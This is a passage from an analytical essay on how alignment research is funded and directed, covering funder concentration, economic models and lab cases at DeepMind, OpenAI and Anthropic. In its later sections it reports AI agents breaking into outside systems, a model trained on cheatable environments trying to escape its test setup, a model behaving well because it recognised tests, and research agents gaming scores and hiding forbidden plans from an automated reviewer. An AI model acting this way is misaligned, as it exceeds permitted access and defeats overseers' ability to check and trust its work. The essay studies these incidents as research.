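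Coefficient Giving asks its strongest grantees how they could spend more, including on computing and salaries, and proudly describes cases where its staff prompted larger plans. One such grantee is Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on AI control, for which staff recommended more than $70 million over two years. This encouragement affects a project's size more than its subject. But groups that can absorb money quickly will grow fastest, and some agendas involve only a few people thinking. Aghion and Tirole's model also suggests that grantees will show less initiative if they expect a well-informed funder to propose the next step.

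The most serious objection is that a dominant funder's mistakes become the whole field's. Suppose one funder pays all 60 researchers in the earlier example and divides them as the ideal planner would, except that four times in ten it wrongly dismisses method B and puts everyone on A. The average chance of success is then 0.743, slightly worse than the 0.747 that credit-seekers reach without direction. If three funders each control a third of the researchers and make this mistake independently at the same rate, the average rises to 0.766, because all three dismiss B only 6 per cent of the time. If they consult the same advisers and make the mistake together, it falls back to 0.743.

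The number of funders therefore matters less than whether they think differently, which the Herfindahl index doesn't measure. Alignment funders appear to share people. Irving and several colleagues from the team that ran the UK's Alignment Project now work at Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. None of this is improper, and in a small field the most knowledgeable people will work with many organizations. But a second opinion may come from a close colleague of whoever gave the first, a problem the WHO's malaria chief saw among the Gates Foundation's grantees.

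Researchers in the companies make the same case for variety. In that government announcement, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Coefficient Giving could get some of the benefit without new funders by letting its grantmakers disagree and fund accordingly. The single extra approval makes this possible, but whether it happens depends on whom the funder hires. Someone who had been a grantee of one agenda and reviewed for another would be more useful to it than a fourth person who believes in the same agenda as three colleagues.

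Funders also have financial ties to the companies whose products worry them. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, the investors it named included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The funders linked to these investors expect to provide about 65 per cent of the money in the table, or 79 per cent with the OpenAI Foundation included. Some of the investors may have since sold or given away their stakes. There are also personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and used to run Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

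A tie to a company could bias a funder towards research the company finds useful, or away from research that embarrasses it. The best-known example so far is evidence against this. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate, and Coefficient Giving has since backed a large expansion of Redwood. But OpenAI had invited Redwood to investigate, and one case is weak evidence about investigations that no company requested.

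The ties also mean that the money could vanish all at once. Berger expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how likely the leading companies are to lose, say, 80 per cent of their value within two years. He suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI. One commenter cited an estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher.

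Another reply to Chen was that money might matter much less after a crash. That would be true if the crash meant the danger had passed, but if it only delayed powerful AI by ten years, researchers would have time for slow, exploratory work just as their income collapsed. Three-year commitments such as Epoch's protect researchers from this better than annual renewals do, provided the funder sets the money aside when it makes the promise.

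### Adding, withholding and switching

People who argue over whether a funder should "direct the field" often mean different actions. A funder can pay new people to pursue a neglected agenda, refuse money to an agenda it judges poor, or get researchers to switch agendas. These actions have very different results in the 60-person example, which starts from the division that credit-seekers choose.

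| What the funder does | On A | On B | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52 | 8 | 0.747 |
| Pays ten new people to work on B, and nobody else moves | 52 | 18 | 0.826 |
| Pays ten new people to work on B, and the others then move as they like | 58 | 12 | 0.797 |
| Stops paying four people on B, who leave the field | 52 | 4 | 0.702 |
| Stops paying four people on A, who leave the field | 48 | 8 | 0.735 |
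| Gets ten people to move from A to B, where they are half as productive | 42 | 18 | 0.758 |

Adding people gives the best result, though it is the only option that costs extra salaries. Its effect depends on how the other researchers respond. When ten newcomers join B, more people compete for the prize there, and in the third row six of the eight people who were already on B move to A. The result is the same as if the funder had hired ten people and let them choose for themselves.

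In practice the pivot penalty would keep many of those six on B, so departures wouldn't fully offset the researchers a funder adds. If a method needs a critical mass, newcomers may even attract others, as the group of four did in the earlier example. A funder who starts a programme on a neglected agenda should therefore check whether the researchers already working on it are leaving for fashionable work, because if they are, the programme has mostly replaced them.

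Adding work also requires the least knowledge, since a mistaken addition leaves existing work alone. It can still do harm when experienced researchers are scarce. Resolution's founders concede that they may recruit the same few senior people other new groups need. In that case, the grant partly shifts senior researchers away from smaller groups, and the funder should count what those groups lose.

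Withholding money is harder to do well. In the table, cutting four people from the weaker method loses almost four times as much as cutting four from the stronger one. A funder who ranks agendas by their chance of success and cuts the bottom one ignores marginal returns. Cutting an agenda is right when it has almost no chance of success or already has more people than it can use. The funder's records are good evidence of overstaffing, but its own doubts are weak evidence that an agenda has almost no chance.

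Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", because it wants to put its most important bets first. Refusing some good proposals is unavoidable, but other donors may treat a refusal from a funder with 56 per cent of the money as an expert verdict. If they do, the remaining four people on B also lose their support and the field's chance falls to 0.648. A short public statement of why the funder leaves an area alone would help. A smaller donor should be more willing to fund an area if the large funder has nobody who understands it, and less willing if the large funder thinks the work cannot succeed. At present, the smaller donor may not be told which reason applies.

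The UK's first round turned down more than nine applicants in ten, some of whom probably had strong ideas outside the reviewers' experience. A large funder can limit the damage from its refusals by letting people who disagree with it allocate part of its budget. Resolution's grant includes a small sum for research elsewhere, but Resolution will choose the recipients. Funding Manifund's regrantors or another round of the S-process would involve more people in the decisions, and a partial lottery would pick among competent proposals without relying on anyone's taste.

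Getting researchers to switch is the only one of the three that overrides anyone directly. In the table, it gains about one percentage point if the funder has the probabilities right. A short deadline lowers that gain, so urgency, the most common argument for switching, is also the one that weakens the case for it most.

Tsimerman's institute will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety and, as with the NIH's requests, some of those who switch will already have wanted to. A number theorist who has worried about AI for years but had no income that would let her work on it gives up nothing she values by accepting. A mathematician who thinks the institute's approach is wrong, but joins because her university has cut its posts, is abandoning her best judgement.

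Coefficient Giving could find out how often the second case occurs. An outside researcher could ask its grantees, in confidence, what they would work on with the same money and no conditions, and compare the answers with their proposals. The Fast Grants survey included a similar question, but the funders ran it themselves. If most alignment grantees would keep doing the same work, the funder is influencing their choices less than its size would lead one to expect. If a third of them named the same abandoned agenda, it would have found a gap that would not have appeared on any list it drew up itself.

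## When should a research lead in an AI laboratory override researchers?

A research lead in an AI company already knows much of what Coefficient Giving would have to ask its grantees. She talks to her researchers every week, sees results months before anyone publishes them and hears which experiments failed. She can also study the company's unreleased models and their training data.

A lead also has more power than a funder to steer research. Researchers turned down by one funder can apply to another, but a lead can assign tasks to employees and allocates the computing power that most experiments need. A researcher who may choose any topic but cannot get the chips to test a large model has little choice in practice. Good alignment researchers can usually find another job, but they lose access to the laboratory's unreleased models if they leave.

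The lead also answers to a company with a product to ship. She may think a problem five years away matters more than next month's release, but she would still have to explain to her boss why the release was late.

### Early and late stages

In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (2008), Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein asked when scientists should control their own research and when managers should. In their model, a line of research has several stages and produces value only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which advances the line with probability p, or an alternative that does not advance it but may be more enjoyable. Scientists discover which they prefer only after seeing the previous stage's results. A university lets them choose, while a company requires the practical strategy and has to pay higher wages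 because scientists dislike losing the choice.

Managers should take control of a stage when

pΠ > z

where Π is the value of having completed the stage and z is what it costs a scientist to follow the strategy they like less. It makes no difference how often scientists would disagree with the manager, because giving orders has a benefit and a cost only when they do. Π is small at the start, since many later stages could still fail, and it grows with each success. Control should therefore pass from scientists to managers once and never pass back.

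Suppose the finished product is worth 100, each stage succeeds half the time, z is 5, and scientists prefer the practical strategy half the time. If basic pay is negligible, pΠ is 50 at the last stage, 24 at the one before, and 11 and 4 at the two before that. Since pΠ exceeds z only in the last three stages, managers should direct those and let scientists choose their own strategy in the earlier ones.

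A scientist who ignores the practical strategy may also discover a new line of research. Aghion and colleagues assume that a company will not pursue such a line, because it is too far from a payoff to justify its wages. If the scientist in the example has a 10 per cent chance of opening a line worth 80, the manager's threshold rises from 5 to 13, and the manager should control only the last two stages.

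*Why Academic Freedom?* (2010), a blog post about the model, notes that Polanyi's argument is weak against officials who want to intervene "just a tiny bit". Aghion and colleagues answer these officials more precisely, arguing that the same small intervention can be harmful in one year and useful five years later.

Their model fits some alignment work well. A filter due in next month's release is at its last stage, and a lead can reasonably tell people to finish it. A theory of why anyone could trust a system much smarter than people is at an early stage. The model is less useful for the many projects in between, because it assumes that the manager knows which strategy is practical. The company's idea of value also differs from society's, so the lead will underrate a safety method that would mostly benefit people outside the company, and may end that line of research.

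A company also has trouble promising to leave its scientists alone. In an extension of the model, managers can pay to learn which strategy is better, and they do so more as the payoff approaches. Scientists agree to their wages before they know how closely the manager will look. Firms such as 3M and Google have let some employees spend a day a week on their own projects, but the employer can take that day back.

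### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from sparse autoencoders, a method it had invested heavily in, and publicly explained why. Sparse autoencoders are programs that break a model's internal activity into many simpler features, in the hope that people can interpret each one.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on a practical task, detecting whether a user wanted help with something harmful. The hard cases were requests that used tricks new to the detector. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Detectors that used the autoencoders' features did worse, although the team had expected them to handle new tricks better. The autoencoders did help the team notice that its data was flawed because only the harmless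 examples contained questions.

The team lowered the method's priority because other projects had also struggled to find tasks on which it beat simpler tools. The team thought interpretability researchers had put too much effort into the method, the crowding that Kitcher's model predicts. It did not call the method useless, and it admitted that "it's extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

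Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed about the lesson. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten a linear probe on this test, and that some of the failures should count against interpretability in general. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he had not relied on that test alone and that his own team disagreed about how much weight to give it.

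The team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published late in 2025, where it wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by judging autoencoders on technical scores instead of useful tasks. Its example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour in Anthropic's usual alignment tests, partly because it recognized that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers weakened that recognition by adjusting the model's internal activity, using the difference between two prompts, and the model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Autoencoders did no better than this method, which required far fewer resources.

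Other studies also found sparse autoencoders disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions in parallel with the DeepMind team's own tests. It is not independent support, because two of its authors belonged to that team, which cited the paper among its reasons for changing course. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used an artificial test in which the true features were known, and the autoencoders found only 9 per cent of them.

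The case is weaker evidence that leads should override researchers. The people who changed course had done the work themselves, and they signed the explanation. Changing course was also easy because most of their skills carried over to the new projects. Anthropic's researchers went on developing a close relative of the method, so the field did not lose it.

The team's new rules may do more harm than its change of method. It now aims to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks, after which researchers look for a task that can test what they have found, and it is sceptical of long-term bets without milestones. In Aghion and colleagues' terms, it treats most interpretability research as if it were at a late stage. One team can do this safely if others don't, but the team has been using its talk and posts to urge other researchers to follow. Nanda (2025) made the case to a wider audience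 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

### Computing power at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that July. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received anything close to the promised share.

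Much of this account comes from people who were unhappy with the company, and outsiders cannot check it without figures for what the team received. But the promise itself was weaker than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of only the capacity secured by a certain date. If the company's total capacity then tripled, that amount would be about 7 per cent of the new total.

OpenAI could limit what the team did without forbidding any topic. A lead can override a research agenda without assigning anyone a task, by giving the agenda's computing power to someone else. The researchers may then appear to have failed when they could not run the experiments. A company that wants its researchers to believe a promise of computing power could state it as a share of current capacity and let an outsider check the allotments each quarter.

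### Anthropic's reassignments

In early April 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers who had been training new models joined them, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The company explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its defences were not keeping up. It had built Mythos, a model that well-resourced attackers might want to steal, and its staff were using many autonomous agents. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

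That month the company also froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models by rewarding success. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults, such as letting a model earn the reward by cheating, and put them back only after someone had fixed them.

Fortune (2026) also dates the start of the security work to April, so these moves were not a response to the incidents that made them well known. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had mistakenly left its test environment open to the internet. Anthropic then paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. According to Axios'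 *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which models run. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

The April reassignment resembles the wartime programmes that worked. It had a definite goal, a way to tell when each team had finished, and a promise that people could return to their previous work. It also produced shared infrastructure, which earns individual researchers little credit. Most of the people it moved were product engineers, so it probably displaced little alignment research.

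But the plan did not cover a danger that mattered three months later. Anthropic conceded that the work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The people who arranged those tests were best placed to notice how weak the protection was, but a company-wide plan had directed everyone's attention elsewhere. Nobody outside the company knows whether any of them had raised the problem.

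Anthropic's later research shows what a lead can do with private data. Its researchers trained a model on 80 of the company's own environments where it could cheat. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems, while the released models did not misbehave to the same degree. An outside funder could not have commissioned this experiment without the company's help. Leads have good reason to ask for such work because few people elsewhere can do it, but they know more than outsiders mainly about the faults of current models.

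### Agents without careers

A lead who overrides AI agents does not harm anyone's career. The agents do not compete for jobs or demand higher pay for dull work, and they can switch methods without the pivot penalty. They also do a growing share of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the rise is more informative than the exact share.

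If z is zero in the model of Aghion and colleagues, the only reason to leave researchers alone is that they might discover new lines of research. Companies neglected those lines because scientists were expensive, but AI agents cost much less. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for its experiments, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. A lead with enough computing power can therefore afford to explore more, if she thinks to do so.

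A research lead who directs AI agents may have to arrange the exploration herself, because competition for credit pushes some human researchers away from crowded methods but doesn't affect agents. In the 60-person example, 60 copies of one agent that each picked the method more likely to work would all choose A and do worse than researchers competing for credit.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues saw this kind of crowding in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Anthropic announced in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Nine Claude agents worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few methods. When each agent started with a different, loosely worded direction, the group progressed faster and finished with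 better results. The best method closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers, who spent seven days tuning known methods, had closed 23 per cent.

More detailed instructions made the agents perform worse, whether they had to choose from a prewritten list of specific ideas or follow a fixed sequence of steps. Planning was useful when it divided the research areas among the agents and left the methods open, much as the wartime research office had done with its contractors.

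Chen and colleagues then gave agents ten known failures of AI models to fix, including deception, flattery and letting users trick the model into breaking its rules. Five agents at a time worked on one failure for up to 48 hours, training small models and comparing scores on public benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

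For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on proposals for seven of the failures. The agents surpassed the best human proposal on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

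This time, thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own, and giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either. The agents clustered heavily around the same ideas, and on flattery 98 per cent of their methods took the same basic approach. But groups that explored a wider range of ideas did not score better.

The two studies may disagree because their agents started with different knowledge. The August agents had a survey of published methods for well-studied failures, so the approach many of them chose was often a good one. The April problem was more open. The August directions were also specific proposals, which had worked poorly in April too. If the difference in starting knowledge explains the disagreement, a lead should spread agents across approaches when nobody knows what works, and can let them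 crowd into one when the literature already contains a good answer. The evidence is thin, since the studies used different models as well as different problems.

### What the lead still has to know

Agents remove some of the obstacles to planning that follow from Hayek's argument. They record every failed experiment, which human researchers seldom do, and a lead can read all of it. They also have no reputation to protect, although they can mislead whoever scores them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance, but eight tried to hide a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. In the April study, agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

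Larger teams of agents may need more supervision. A study summarized on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

Both studies also depended on a score that somebody had chosen. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from thinking up and running experiments to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. A good score also may not carry over outside the test. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the April agents' best ideas on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

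Whoever decides what to measure therefore faces the knowledge problem. A lead who sends agents wherever scores are rising will send them to failures that already have benchmarks. To do better, she has to know which unmeasured failures matter, and experienced researchers disagree about that. Agents cannot learn this from the literature if it doesn't cover those failures either.

Human researchers also protect a laboratory from its lead's mistakes by not doing exactly as she says. Suppose a lead in the 60-person example wrongly dismisses method B and puts everybody on A, which gives a 0.665 chance of success. If six researchers quietly work on B anyway, the chance rises to 0.731. Sixty obedient agents would all work on A. A lead can also direct agents without anyone's consent, so she gets less warning when she is wrong.

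### Pressure, dissent and rival laboratories

Commercial pressure makes those mistakes more likely to go in one direction. A lead whose company is about to release a model will tend to favour work that makes the model acceptable, and she can describe the choice as urgent. Leads can also put safety ahead of speed, as Anthropic did in 2026 and as OpenAI did that August when it paused some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes former OpenAI board member Helen Toner calling the pause a positive sign, but warns that market pressure will influence how long such efforts last.

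The same article lists four people who had led safety or ethics work at OpenAI and had recently left. Whatever their reasons, each departure removed someone with the standing to object. Those who stay may hesitate to criticize someone who decides their pay and computing power. Public arguments like the one between Nanda and Marks partly make up for this, because Marks did not work for Nanda.

Disagreement between laboratories can matter more to the field than disagreement within them. Like the programme directors who each backed a single method, a lead can be quite authoritarian without harming the field, as long as other leads make different choices and the laboratories publish what they learn.

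Research leads at different laboratories have little reason to choose different agendas. Each wants her own laboratory to be the one that succeeds, they hire from the same small group of people, and their AI agents learn from much the same literature. Each also knows far less about her rivals' unpublished plans than about her own staff's. Before closing an agenda, a lead should at least find out whether any other laboratory is still working on it, since hers may be the last one with the models and chips to do so.

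Agents could make it cheaper to let researchers disagree with the lead. The April study used 800 hours of agents' work and cost about $18,000, including computing. At that price, a lead could give any researcher who loses an argument enough agents to test the rejected idea before the lead's decision is final. The lead would still have to decide whether to fund ideas that no quick experiment can test.
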